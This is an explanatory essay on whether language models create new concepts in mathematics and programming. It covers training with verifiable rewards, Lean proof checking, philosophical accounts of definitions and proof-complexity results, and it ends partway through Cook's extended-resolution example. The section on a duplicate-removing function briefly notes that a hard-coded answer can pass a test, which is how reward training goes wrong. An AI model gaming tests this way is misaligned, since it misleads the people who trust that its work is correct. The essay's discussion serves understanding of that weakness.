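# Large language models and the creation of concepts in mathematics and programming

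## How language models prove theorems and write programs

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Since 2025 such models have moved from competition puzzles to research mathematics, and they write working software on request. Most of this work is formal problem solving, in which someone supplies a statement to prove or a specification to meet, and the model looks for a proof, object or program that fits. Mathematicians and programmers also do the earlier work of deciding which definitions to state the problem in, which quantities to name, and how to divide a program into parts. This earlier work is concept formation, the introduction of a new definition, abstraction or framework that changes what people can easily state or find.

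*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose authors include the mathematician Terence Tao, makes much the same distinction. It describes rapid progress on well-defined problems, notes that research also involves choosing questions and developing definitions, and lists generating conjectures and concepts among five priorities for further work. Success at proving theorems leaves open whether models can create concepts, in large part because of how developers train them and what a proof checker or a test can detect.

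### Training on text, then on rewards

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. In its basic training, a language model receives some text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the one that actually came next more probable. Repeating this over enormous amounts of text, including mathematics and program code, produces a network that can reproduce grammar, facts and many standard techniques, none of which a programmer wrote into it.

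According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, the deeper layers of such networks combine simple features into more abstract ones, and the networks learn the features at every layer during training. One could call such a feature a concept, but it is stored in the weights without a name or definition that a mathematician could use.

The same assessment attributes recent gains increasingly to training after the text stage, and to letting a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. In mathematics and programming, much of this later training uses verifiable rewards, which are signals a machine can compute. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on building such training tasks, describes one round of this training. The model receives a question and generates several solutions, a checking program gives each one a 1 or a 0, and an algorithm changes the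 model's weights to make the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the model writes eight answers, three of which end in 408. Those three get a 1, and the model becomes slightly more likely to use the reasoning that led to them.

*DéjàQ* (2026), another paper on training problems, gives the usual objective. Training maximises the average of

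r − βD

where r is the reward of 0 or 1, D measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of an earlier reference copy, and β sets how heavily drift counts. In mathematics r may come from comparing an answer with a known one; in programming it may come from running tests.

The reward r does not depend on whether a solution contains an idea that would help elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that rewards of this sort usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. It adds that positive rewards may be rare on hard tasks, so that training becomes a problem of exploration. Such training may still produce concepts, because if inventing a definition makes a proof go through, the definition is rewarded along with the rest of the proof. However, r gives no extra credit for a definition that would also shorten many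 later proofs.

### Trying, checking and trying again

A model can help prove a theorem even if its first attempts are wrong. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, a mathematician then at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT on a question about an optimisation method that had been open since 1983. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* recounts that ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs, though their earlier steps were often correct. Ryu checked each proof, kept the correct parts and fed them back with a new prompt. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later.

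Ryu did the checking by hand. An agent automates this cycle. It is a model that acts in a loop, alone or with other agents, using tools such as a code runner or a proof checker. The model proposes a step, the tool runs it, and the resulting error message or new state goes into the model's next input. Jiang and colleagues call a workflow "agentic" only if it keeps information between calls, including accepted fragments and failed branches, and chooses among operations such as planning, looking up known results and repairing a broken proof. They note that this does not change the standard of proof, since the same checker still verifies the proof.

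*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude used this loop to write a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had already proved, in 13 million lines of code over 11 days. The loop depends on a checker that can reject a wrong step without a person's help, which is why so much of the work uses Lean.

### What Lean checks: a theorem about even numbers

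Lean is a programming language and proof checker. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as a language for precise definitions, statements and proofs, and says the main reason to use it is the large body of verified mathematics in its library, Mathlib. A small trusted component, the kernel, must accept every proof (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). People used to write Lean code by hand, but the blog Computational Complexity remarked in September 2026 that this was no more necessary than writing Python by hand, since AI generates both.

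An example from the textbook *Mathematics in Lean*, put into current syntax, shows the parts:

```
def IsEven (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem isEven_mul (m n : ℕ) (h : IsEven n) : IsEven (m * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  exact ⟨m * k, by rw [hk]; ring⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n as even if there is some k with n = 2k. The next line states the theorem that if n is even, then m × n is even for any m. The last two lines prove it. Since n is even, there is a k with n = 2k. Showing that m × n is even requires a number whose double is m × n, and the proof uses m × k. Substituting 2k for n leaves the identity m × 2k = 2 × (m × k), which a built-in procedure called `ring` proves.

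The exercise gives the solver the definition of evenness, the statement to prove and the rules of arithmetic. The solver has to find m × k, an auxiliary construction that is useful only in this proof. Finding it takes some thought but no new concept, because evenness is already defined.

If the 2 in the first line becomes a 3 and nothing else changes, Lean still accepts the proof, because m × 3k = 3 × (m × k) is also true. The file then proves a fact about multiples of three under the name "even". The kernel has worked correctly, since every step follows from the definitions. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but that this doesn't show it is the statement somebody intended.

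Experts also face this problem in their work. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles and looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake does little harm, since no proof of a false statement will compile. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is worse, because a proof of the easier statement may well exist. In other cases, the code doesn't match the paper. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean files in October 2026, around 38 had files that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that they did.

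Reading the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Xena reported no known claim that anyone had carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. The best evidence that the statement was right was that the system had proved it. This is decent evidence here because omitting a group from the list would make the theorem false. It would be much weaker for a theorem that stays true even with garbled definitions, such as the one about even numbers.

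The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers, shows how people and machines can divide the work. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies 17 million lines of Lean. The statement was already in Mathlib, and specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Volunteers compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several checkers accepted the proof, so people could trust it without understanding it.

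Expert vetting of the kind just described can't show whether a faithful definition is worth having. For example, one could define a "semi-even" number as any number that is even or equal to 17. The definition means just what it seems to mean, and Lean would accept it and any number of true theorems about it, but nobody would want those theorems. A definition's worth depends on what people can do with it afterwards, which the kernel doesn't check.

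Avigad and colleagues, seven mathematicians with long experience of formal proof, call the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem impressive but probably of little lasting value. The theorem was not in doubt, so the code's value depended on what others could build on it. They say that one purpose of formalisation is to adjust concepts, making them more elegant or better suited to a particular use. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a better outcome from a workshop that formalised the prime number theorem. Mathematicians had proved that theorem in 1896, but the definitions and lemmas added to Lean's library along the way can be used in later work.

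### What a test checks: a function that removes duplicates

Most software comes without a proof. Programmers rely instead on a test suite, a collection of small checks that run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. Here is a function in Python with a single test:

```
def unique(items):
    result = []
    for item in items:
        if item not in result:
            result.append(item)
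    return result

assert unique(["ana", "ben", "ana"]) == ["ana", "ben"]
```

The function takes a list and returns it without repeats, keeping the first occurrence of each item. The last line is the test. A model asked to write this code would typically receive the function's name, a sentence about its purpose and the test, and would have to write the loop in the middle.

A test is weaker than a proof because it covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. A function whose whole body is `return ["ana", "ben"]` passes this test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) identifies this weakness as the way training on verifiable rewards can go wrong, since incorrect solutions can pass the check. More tests reduce the risk, and a proof reduces it further. Lean's home page shows a search routine with a theorem that covers every sorted list and guarantees that if the routine reports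 nothing found, the value is absent from the range searched. MIT lecture notes cite an authorisation system at Amazon's cloud business where a Lean model and proofs exposed bugs that testing had missed.

A proof that a program is correct shows only that it meets its specification. If the specification of `unique` just required the result to contain each item once, a version that returned the names in alphabetical order would satisfy it, even if the user wanted to keep the original order.

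The code treats two entries as duplicates when their text is identical, and neither the test nor the specification checks whether that is the right choice. If the list holds newsletter subscribers, "ana" and "Ana" may be the same person, and two entries reading "ana" may be different people. A better program might give each subscriber a distinct identity at sign-up and refuse a second registration then, which would make `unique` unnecessary. Even a thousand tests for `unique` would not reveal this, because they would all be written on the assumption that the program should remove repeated text. Deciding what counts as the same subscriber, and which part of the program should be responsible for it, is concept formation in software.

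### The position in December 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI models were offering proofs of decades-old conjectures nearly every week (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?*, 2026). On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each in 2000 (Plus Maths, *AI versus mathematics?*). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote afterwards that he did not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. In software, agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

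Both of these famous problems had precise statements long before any language model existed, so solving them did not require anyone to choose the question, but it may still have required new concepts. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof without having to identify its new ideas, and they looked forward to work that would explain them. A proof of that length could contain definitions that number theorists will use for decades, many auxiliary constructions like m × k, or older ideas in a combination nobody had tried.

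Any such result therefore raises three separate questions: was the problem solved, did solving it take a new concept, and did the model or a person supply that concept? Lean can check only the first, and only once people agree on how to state the problem. A model might also solve some hard problems without forming anything worth calling a concept, if it can try enough combinations of existing ideas and has a reliable checker to reject the failures.

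## What it means to form a concept

The everyday word "idea" is too loose for judging whether a solution contains a new concept. Forming a concept differs from solving a problem or naming a thing because it changes what people can easily state or find. A small puzzle illustrates the difference.

In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, Asvin G. (2025) asks whether dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a plain 8 by 8 board. Anyone who tries one arrangement after another learns almost nothing from each failure, since the next arrangement might work. But if the squares are coloured alternately blue and yellow, with the missing corners blue, every domino must cover one square of each colour. Since 30 blue squares and 32 yellow ones remain, no arrangement can succeed.

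Answering the question, by whatever method, is problem solving. Colouring the board also adds a description that the question did not contain, and this description replaces a vast search with one count. Merely giving the damaged board a new name, such as "clipped board", would not have brought the answer any closer.

Names can still matter a good deal. In his April 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis quotes the mathematician Peter Scholze on objects that Scholze calls diamonds. Scholze had a rough idea of them for a long time but could only really start thinking about them once he had a good name, which took him several months or perhaps a year to find. Writing down the correct definition took another two or three years.

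Recombination, or solving a problem by joining existing ideas, often happens without concept formation. For example, someone can use a theorem about numbers to answer a question about shapes without defining anything new. But joining existing ideas can also produce a new concept, so it is hard to draw a clear line between recombination and concept formation.

### Four grades of contribution

One can sort what a solver contributes by how far its use extends.

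| Grade | What the solver adds | In mathematics | In software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known method | A choice among techniques already in use | Looking for an invariant, a quantity that no permitted move changes | Sorting a list to bring its repeats together |
| Auxiliary construction | An object, lemma or definition for one problem, with no use yet shown beyond it | The number m × k in the proof about even numbers | A temporary list inside one function |
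| Reusable concept | A definition that shortens or enables work on many problems, including ones its author did not have in mind | The degree of a vertex | A subscriber identity that sign-up, billing and unsubscribing all rely on |
| Conceptual framework | A connected set of definitions that changes which questions people ask | Linear algebra | The relational database |

The concept of the degree of a vertex comes from Leonhard Euler's work on Königsberg, where seven bridges joined four landmasses. People had tried and failed to find a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. Euler noticed that a walker who enters a landmass must also leave it, so every landmass except the start and the finish needs an even number of bridges. The four landmasses had 5, 3, 3 and 3 bridges, so no such walk exists. The same argument applies to any network if each landmass is drawn as a point, called a vertex,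 and the number of bridges that meet there is called its degree. The walk is impossible if more than two vertices have odd degree.

Federico Aschieri's *What Is Creativity?* recounts how linear algebra formed over about two centuries. Leibniz and Cramer arranged the coefficients of equations in grids to compute solutions. By the middle of the nineteenth century, Eisenstein, Cayley and Sylvester were treating such a grid, the matrix, as a single object that could be multiplied by another. In 1844 Grassmann dropped coordinates and worked with ideas such as dimension and linear independence, and in 1888 Peano turned these ideas into the definition of a vector space that students still learn. Mathematicians who had once asked for the solutions of particular equations could now ask what dimension a space has, or which transformations leave part of it unchanged. Schneier's *No, AI Doesn't Mean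 the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* describes such work as finding the objects a question depends on and building a theory to explain them.

An idea's grade measures how widely it applies, not how hard it was to find. A child can understand evenness, one of the most reusable concepts in arithmetic, while picking the right known method can take a brilliant mathematician years.

### Implicit and explicit concepts

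In an essay revised in March 2026, Asvin G. defines a concept very broadly, as anything that reshapes a search landscape. The landscape is the tree of all sequences of moves available to a solver. An implicit concept changes which moves the solver tries first, without changing the moves themselves. For example, the Go program AlphaGo contains a network that assigns a probability to each legal move, so the search concentrates on promising lines. An explicit concept adds a move. Geometers using ruler and compass needed a new approach for each pair of curves they wanted to intersect, until Descartes's coordinates let them write down equations and solve them. Arabic numerals had a similar effect on arithmetic. To test whether 4,716 is divisible by 3, one can add its digits and check whether the sum, 18, is divisible by 3. Roman numerals offer no such easy pattern.

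Explicit concepts tend to become implicit with use. Euler had to work out the concept of vertex degree, but a student of graph theory absorbs it from examples and then applies it without thinking.

This distinction cuts across the four grades. Implicit concepts mainly help a solver choose among known methods, because experience makes some techniques look more promising than others. Colouring the board is explicit because it adds a move, but judged on one puzzle it is only an auxiliary construction. Asvin G. likewise calls a concept that helps with a single problem closer to a trick. AlphaGo's learned preferences are harder to classify. They apply as broadly as a reusable concept, across countless positions, but no player can cite them or build a further definition on them. Reusable concepts and frameworks therefore have to be explicit, at least if other people are to use them.

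Under the broad definition, a hint such as "try induction" would also count as a concept, because it changes the order of a search. This definition may suit a theory of search, but it is too inclusive for deciding whether a model has formed anything new.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) distinguishes combinational, exploratory and transformational creativity by how ideas arise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared the atom to a solar system. Exploratory creativity works within a conceptual space, an accepted style of thinking with its own rules, and finds ideas that those rules already allowed. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden compares it to leaving the motorway for a small road that was already on the map.

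Transformational creativity changes which ideas people can think of. Chemists who assumed that all organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms could not have proposed the right structure for benzene. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that its carbon atoms form a ring, which led to the development of aromatic chemistry.

This partly matches the grades. Finding m × k is exploration, because the rules of arithmetic already allowed it, and creating a framework such as linear algebra is plausibly transformation. Combination can fall under different grades, because joining two ideas can produce a single solution or, as with Descartes, a new way of doing geometry.

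Reusable concepts in mathematics fit Boden's test for transformation badly. The test is that people can now generate ideas that they could not have generated before, but a definition in a formal system only abbreviates. Whatever one can prove about bridges with the word "degree", one can also prove by writing out "the number of bridges at this landmass" each time. Read strictly, the test would imply that no such definition transforms mathematics. Concept formation therefore has to concern what people can *easily* state or find. A definition may make some facts about bridges far easier to reach without changing which facts are provable.

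Boden concedes that there is no clear boundary between exploration and transformation, because any change of rule, however trivial, permits structures that were impossible before. Someone has to judge whether the change is fundamental. She still resists the suggestion, which she attributes to Wiggins, that transformation is merely exploration at a higher level. She answers that only transformation alters any of the space's initial rules.

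She also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. This distinction applies readily to language models, and it matters when a model's training text includes much of the published literature, since the model may seem to invent a definition that somebody published decades earlier.

### Euler's formula and the definition of a polyhedron

The philosopher Imre Lakatos objected to the view of definitions as dispensable abbreviations, because it has nothing to say about how mathematics grows. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, stages a classroom discussion of polyhedra, solids with flat faces such as cubes and pyramids. If V is the number of vertices, or corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then Euler's formula states that

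V − E + F = 2

A cube, for instance, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

Even this statement depended on new concepts. In a manuscript of about 1639, Descartes gave the total number of angles on all the faces as 2F + 2V − 4 and noted that there are twice as many of these angles as edges. Together these facts give 2E = 2F + 2V − 4, which is Euler's formula multiplied by two, but Descartes did not take that step. Lakatos argues that he was still thinking in terms of angles and faces, whereas Euler, a century later, made vertices and edges the basic things to count. Euler even introduced a new word for an edge, *acies*, because the old word meant the side of a flat figure.

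The teacher in the dialogue offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811. The teacher imagines that the surface of the cube is thin rubber. Cutting out one face and stretching the rest flat lowers the total to 8 − 12 + 5 = 1. A diagonal drawn across each of the five remaining faces adds one edge and one face, so the total is still 8 − 17 + 10 = 1. The teacher then removes the triangles one by one. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or a vertex, two edges and a face, and neither changes the total. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and restoring the missing face brings the total for the cube to 2.

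The pupils criticize first the proof and then the formula. Removing a triangle from the middle of the flat map removes a face but no edge, which breaks the last step of the proof. The cube still obeys the formula, so the teacher tries to repair the proof by requiring a suitable order of removal. Other examples refute the formula itself. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 instead of 2. Two tetrahedra (triangular pyramids) that share one edge give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3, and two that share only a corner give 7 − 12 + 8 = 3.

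One pupil responds by changing the definition. At first a polyhedron is a solid whose surface consists of polygons. After the hollow cube it becomes a surface made of polygons. After the tetrahedra, the pupil adds that exactly two polygons must meet at each edge, and that it must be possible to get from any polygon to any other without passing through a vertex. A classmate mockingly proposes to define a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula, which would make the theorem true but worthless. Lakatos calls changing the definition to exclude counterexamples monster-barring. Each new clause excludes the example that prompted it without explaining why the formula holds in the cases where it does.

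A better repair starts from the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks. Gregory Currie, describing Lakatos's method, explains that the mathematician finds the hidden assumption and adds it to the theorem as a condition. The hollow cube and both pairs of tetrahedra break the stretching step, because their surfaces will not lie flat even with one face removed. The repaired theorem therefore covers only polyhedra whose surface can be stretched flat once a face is removed. This one condition excludes all the counterexamples that the pupil's clauses exclude, and one that they miss. A solid shaped like a picture frame can have 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, for a total of 0. It meets the pupil's final definition, but its surface runs around a hole, so removing one face does not make it possible to stretch the rest flat.

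The flattening condition was at first one step in a proof and later became a way of classifying shapes. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), a blog post, quotes a description of a later stage of the method, in which mathematicians look for the new concept in the proofs of other theorems and may find that several of them use it. This is how an auxiliary construction becomes a reusable concept. The counterexamples then become examples. Mathematicians now use V − E + F to tell surfaces apart, since it equals 2 for any surface that can be deformed into a sphere and 0 for a ring. Not every concept has such a history, though. The same post warns that mathematicians' discussions of how to generalise the notion of a smooth space did not follow the pattern of proofs and refutations.

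### What makes a definition natural

The flattening condition is better than monster-barring because it comes from the reason the formula holds. The merits of other definitions are harder to see. Jamie Tappenden's *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions* discusses one that looks thoroughly artificial.

For an odd prime p, the Legendre symbol (n/p) is 0 if p divides n. Otherwise, it is 1 if n leaves the same remainder as a perfect square when divided by p, and −1 if it does not. For example, squares that are not divisible by 7 leave remainders of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7, so (n/7) is 1 if n leaves one of those remainders and −1 if it leaves 3, 5 or 6. Like the definition of "semi-even" numbers, which are even or equal to 17, this definition seems to put unrelated cases under one label.

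Its immediate use was to shorten a theorem. The law of quadratic reciprocity links two questions that seem to have nothing to do with each other, whether p matches a square on division by q and whether q matches one on division by p. With the symbol, the law for two different odd primes fits on one line:

(p/q) × (q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4)

For 3 and 7, the right-hand side is −1. Accordingly, 7 leaves the same remainder as a perfect square when divided by 3, but 3 does not when divided by 7. Dirichlet used a slightly more general symbol to cut Carl Friedrich Gauss's first proof from eight cases to two.

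Tappenden argues that whether the symbol is natural or merely hides the cases inside its own definition is a mathematical question, which mathematicians can answer. One piece of evidence that it is natural is that it respects multiplication, so that (mn/p) = (m/p)(n/p). The semi-even numbers fail a comparable check. Every multiple of an even number is even, but 17 is semi-even and 3 × 17 = 51 is not. Stronger evidence came much later, from the search for similar laws about cubes and higher powers. Mathematicians had to extend the number system, and nearly two centuries of work led to the Artin reciprocity law. Its central function, the Artin symbol, reduces to the Legendre symbol for ordinary squares, which nobody could have predicted from the form of the original definition.

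Tappenden ties a definition's fruitfulness to its having significant consequences, especially ones that help to explain why something is true. By this standard even a familiar definition can lose its place. Schoolchildren learn that a prime is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide. Number theorists prefer a different property, which is that whenever a prime divides a product, it divides one of the factors. The two agree for ordinary whole numbers. They come apart among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where

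6 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5)

Here 2 divides 6 but divides neither factor, although 2 has only trivial divisors. The most important facts about primes depend on the property about products, so number theorists called that property "prime" and the school property "irreducible".

### A theorem that was easy once the definitions were right

Bessis describes a much faster case from his own work on Garside theory, an algebraic subject that grew out of the study of braids. In a preprint he never submitted to a journal, he proved Theorem 0.5, which he regards as his second-best result, in a few pages of fairly ordinary group theory. He also found the exact statement easy to write down. The hard part was sensing that "something like Theorem 0.5" ought to hold and finding a framework in which it was easy to express. He gives most of the credit to Definitions 2.4 and 9.3. The rest of the preparation, he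 recalls, consisted of replacing the axioms in about a dozen classical papers with slightly more general ones.

Bessis also used Definition 9.3 as a key part of his solution of the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, a classical problem about whether the loops in certain spaces determine the spaces' essential shape. The new language now appears in a 700-page book on Garside theory.

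Bessis himself says the theorem was easy after the definitions, but someone who has worked with a definition for years may underestimate what was left to do. The K(π,1) result is firmer evidence, because the definition helped with a problem that mathematicians had posed long before. Definition 9.3 is a reusable concept by the grades above.

While writing the idea up, Bessis discovered that it was essentially equivalent to a construction by Bökstedt, Hsiang and Madsen in algebraic K-theory, a different branch of mathematics. In Boden's terms, it was new to him but not wholly new in history. He thinks a good language model might have found the resemblance while he still had no clear idea where his work was leading. He calls the stock of unnoticed connections in existing mathematics the Overhang, and expects it to be gigantic.

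If a model had pointed out the resemblance and used it to solve the conjecture, it would have made a valuable connection between two fields. It would have formed a concept only if it had also stated what the two constructions share, in a form that other people could use again.

### Bridges, late successes and early judgements

Bridges between known fields can fall into any of the four grades. Using a theorem from one field to settle a single question in another is a choice among known methods, or an auxiliary construction if it requires a specially made object. Coordinates are part of a framework because they let mathematicians carry whole classes of problems from geometry to algebra. Bessis also recalls John McKay's remark that 196,883 + 1 = 196,884. The smaller number came from the study of the Monster, an enormous group of symmetries, and the larger from modular forms, which then seemed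 unrelated. McKay did not yet have a concept to explain this striking coincidence. Richard Borcherds later proved the conjecture that grew out of it, and received the Fields Medal in 1998.

A contribution's grade can change after its author has finished with it, so any grade needs a date. Colouring would count as auxiliary if its only success were the board with missing corners. But it also proves that tiles of 1 by 4 squares cannot cover a 10-by-10 board. If successive diagonals of the board take four colours in rotation, the colours occur 25, 26, 25 and 24 times, while each tile always covers one square of each colour. The grade of Grassmann's ideas changed more. Mathematicians ignored them for decades, and anyone grading them in 1850 would have found almost no use of them beyond his own book. After Peano, they belonged to a framework.

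People sometimes recognise a good concept early. Gauss judged quadratic reciprocity to be exceptionally rich and found eight proofs of it, and nearly a century later David Hilbert put the search for its most general form on his list of central problems. Bessis observes that the contemporaries of Descartes, Newton and Leibniz could tell that something major had happened. But people also reject good ideas, and Boden recalls that they reviled Ignaz Semmelweis for saying that doctors could prevent puerperal fever by washing their hands. Historians write about the hunches that came true and rarely about definitions that a great mathematician admired and everyone else forgot, so cases like Gauss's don't show how often early judgements fail.

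Some signs of a conceptual advance can be checked immediately, such as whether a definition merges cases or excludes counterexamples that its author had not considered. Judging how widely a definition applies takes longer, because other people have to try it on other problems. According to Bessis, solving a big conjecture used to be enough to prove a conceptual advance, because people could hardly solve one without it. He argues that this no longer holds now that AI can prove theorems. For a proof only weeks old, one can identify any new definitions and check for the early signs, but it is too soon to say how widely the definitions will be used.

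### Whether every concept is a recombination

A more radical objection is that nobody ever forms a wholly new concept. A reader commenting on Aschieri's essay argues that if true intelligence requires a concept that owes nothing to the past, then human intelligence does not exist either. The reader cites Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which depended on Richard Hamilton's earlier work. Every definition in Lean's library is likewise an arrangement of older material, since one can unfold it repeatedly until only basic terms remain.

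A concept can be new even when all its ingredients are old, so a better test is what people can do with it. Vertex degree combines counting with the idea of bridges meeting land, both of which were familiar long before Euler. After him, people could treat the combination as a single thing, apply it to networks he had never seen, and use it to define other things. A random combination of old terms, such as "even or equal to 17", doesn't have these uses.

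The reply creates a problem for some critics of AI. Aschieri grants that current models can reason analytically, which he defines as thinking with concepts already found in the premises, the desired conclusion or established techniques. If concepts are traced back far enough, that definition covers all reasoning, including Euler's. His account of synthetic intelligence, which he doubts that models have, draws a clearer distinction because it requires new concepts that are "general and worthwhile in their own right". Concepts can meet that standard to different degrees, depending on what they are useful for. There are many cases between using two known theorems together once and defining a vector space. To place a new proof among them, one has to find the definitions it introduces and see what else people can do with them.

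## Why the right definition can make a hard problem easy

A definition can decide whether somebody solves a problem because it can make the proof much shorter. People can always write a definition out in full, as with the degree of a vertex, but doing so throughout a short proof can make it too long for any computer to store. For some proof systems, logicians have worked out exactly how much longer proofs can get without definitions.

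### What a definition cannot do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives two conditions that a definition traditionally has to meet. Let L be the original language, and L⁺ the language with a new term and its definition added.

- Conservativeness: any statement of L that is provable in L⁺ is provable in L.
- Eliminability: for any statement A of L⁺, there is a statement of L that is provably equivalent to A in L⁺.

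Suppose L is arithmetic and the new word is "even". Eliminability means that "6n is even" can be restated without the word as "there is a k with 6n = 2k". Conservativeness means that if a fact stated without "even" can be proved using the word, it can also be proved without it. For example, one can prove that no whole numbers a and b satisfy 2a + 4b = 7 by noting that the left side is even and 7 is not. The proof without the word is also easy. The equation would make 7 equal to 2(a + 2b), but 7 is not twice any whole number.

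The encyclopedia's example of a failed definition makes x a G if x > y and x < 10, without fixing y. Setting y to 3 makes 5 a G, but setting it to 7 means 5 is not a G. Ordinary logic lets one derive anything from this contradiction, so the supposed definition lets one prove many statements that were not provable before.

Whitehead and Russell called the definitions in their *Principia Mathematica* "typographical conveniences". The encyclopedia disagrees, because a definition can give a language a predicate it had no single expression for. Even if they were right, convenience could matter a great deal, because neither condition limits length. A list of 30 definitions, each using the previous one twice, fits on a page, but the last definition written out in the original vocabulary contains 2³⁰ copies of the first term, more than a billion.

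### Thirty-one dominoes

A chessboard with two opposite corners removed is a small example of how the right definition can make a problem easy. Colouring the squares is enough to show that 31 dominoes cannot cover the board, because each domino covers one square of each colour and the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

In 1964 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed this puzzle as a hard test for automated provers. He stated it in formal logic, where the squares have no colours. One way to state it in logic is to use a yes-or-no variable for each of the 108 places where a domino could lie, which gives 2¹⁰⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³². A sensible program would abandon most of these early, as soon as two dominoes overlapped or a square became impossible to cover, but each failure would rule out only the arrangements that share the same mistake.

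Asvin G. measures the value of a computation by how far it shifts someone's confidence in a conjecture. A calculation that raises confidence from 50% to 95% is very informative, even though its result was fixed all along. The count of colours is worth much more than a failed arrangement because it shifts confidence much further.

He also argues that some problems require a new language because the old one cannot express the decisive computation. This is too strong for ordinary mathematics, where a definition that meets the eliminability condition can always be removed. For example, a square has the first colour if its row number plus its column number is even, and the other colour if the sum is odd, so the whole argument could be written in terms of these sums without mentioning colour. The claim fits better when the rules of proof are so restrictive that they provide no efficient way of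 counting, as in resolution, the method behind many automated provers.

### Pigeons, holes and Haken's bound

According to the pigeonhole principle, n + 1 pigeons cannot occupy n holes with at most one pigeon in each. To prove this by resolution, one assumes that the pigeons do fit and derives a contradiction. Every line of the proof is a clause, a list of simple statements or their negations, at least one of which must be true. The only rule is that from "X or P" and "Y or not P" one may conclude "X or Y", since P is either true or false. The proof is complete when it reaches the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy.

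For three pigeons A, B and C and two holes, let A1 mean that pigeon A is in hole 1. The starting clauses are:

```
A1 or A2            B1 or B2            C1 or C2
not A1 or not B1    not A1 or not C1    not B1 or not C1
not A2 or not B2    not A2 or not C2    not B2 or not C2
```

The top row puts each pigeon in a hole, and the other two rows stop any two pigeons from sharing. With numbers this small, resolution soon reaches a contradiction. But *The intractability of resolution* (Haken, 1985) proved that the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially as pigeons and holes are added. *Resolution Proofs of Generalized Pigeonhole Principles* (Buss and Turán, 1988) extended the result to cases where the pigeons outnumber the holes by a fixed factor, such as two to one.

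A child can see that four pigeons won't fit in three holes by counting. Nordström and de Rezende (2023), in the university lecture notes *Lecture 20*, attribute Haken's bound to resolution's inability to count. The chessboard problem has the same difficulty. Dantchev (2002), in *On Resolution Complexity of Matching Principles*, proved a tight lower bound for it, and its shortest resolution proofs also grow exponentially with the size of the board.

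These results concern the shortest possible proof, so they apply to any solver confined to resolution. Even one that never tried a useless step would have to write out the whole proof.

### Cook's definition

In 1976, nine years before Haken's theorem, the computer scientist Stephen Cook published a way around the obstacle. He used extended resolution, which keeps the single rule but lets a proof introduce new variables, each with clauses that define it. His proof removes one pigeon and one hole at a time.

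In the example, suppose pigeon C and hole 2 are to go. If pigeon A was in hole 2, it needs somewhere else to live, and it can take hole 1 if C has just left it. Cook's new variable A′ means that A is in hole 1 after this change:

A′ ↔ A1 or (A2 and C1)

As clauses, the definition reads:

```
not A' or A1 or A2
not A' or A1 or C1
A' or not A1
A' or not A2 or not C1
```

Four applications of the resolution rule now show that A has a place after the change:

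```
1. C1 or not A2    from  C1 or C2    and  not A2 or not C2
2. A' or not A2    from  line 1      and  A' or not A2 or not C1
3. A' or A1        from  line 2      and  A1 or A2
4. A'              from  line 3      and  A' or not A1
```

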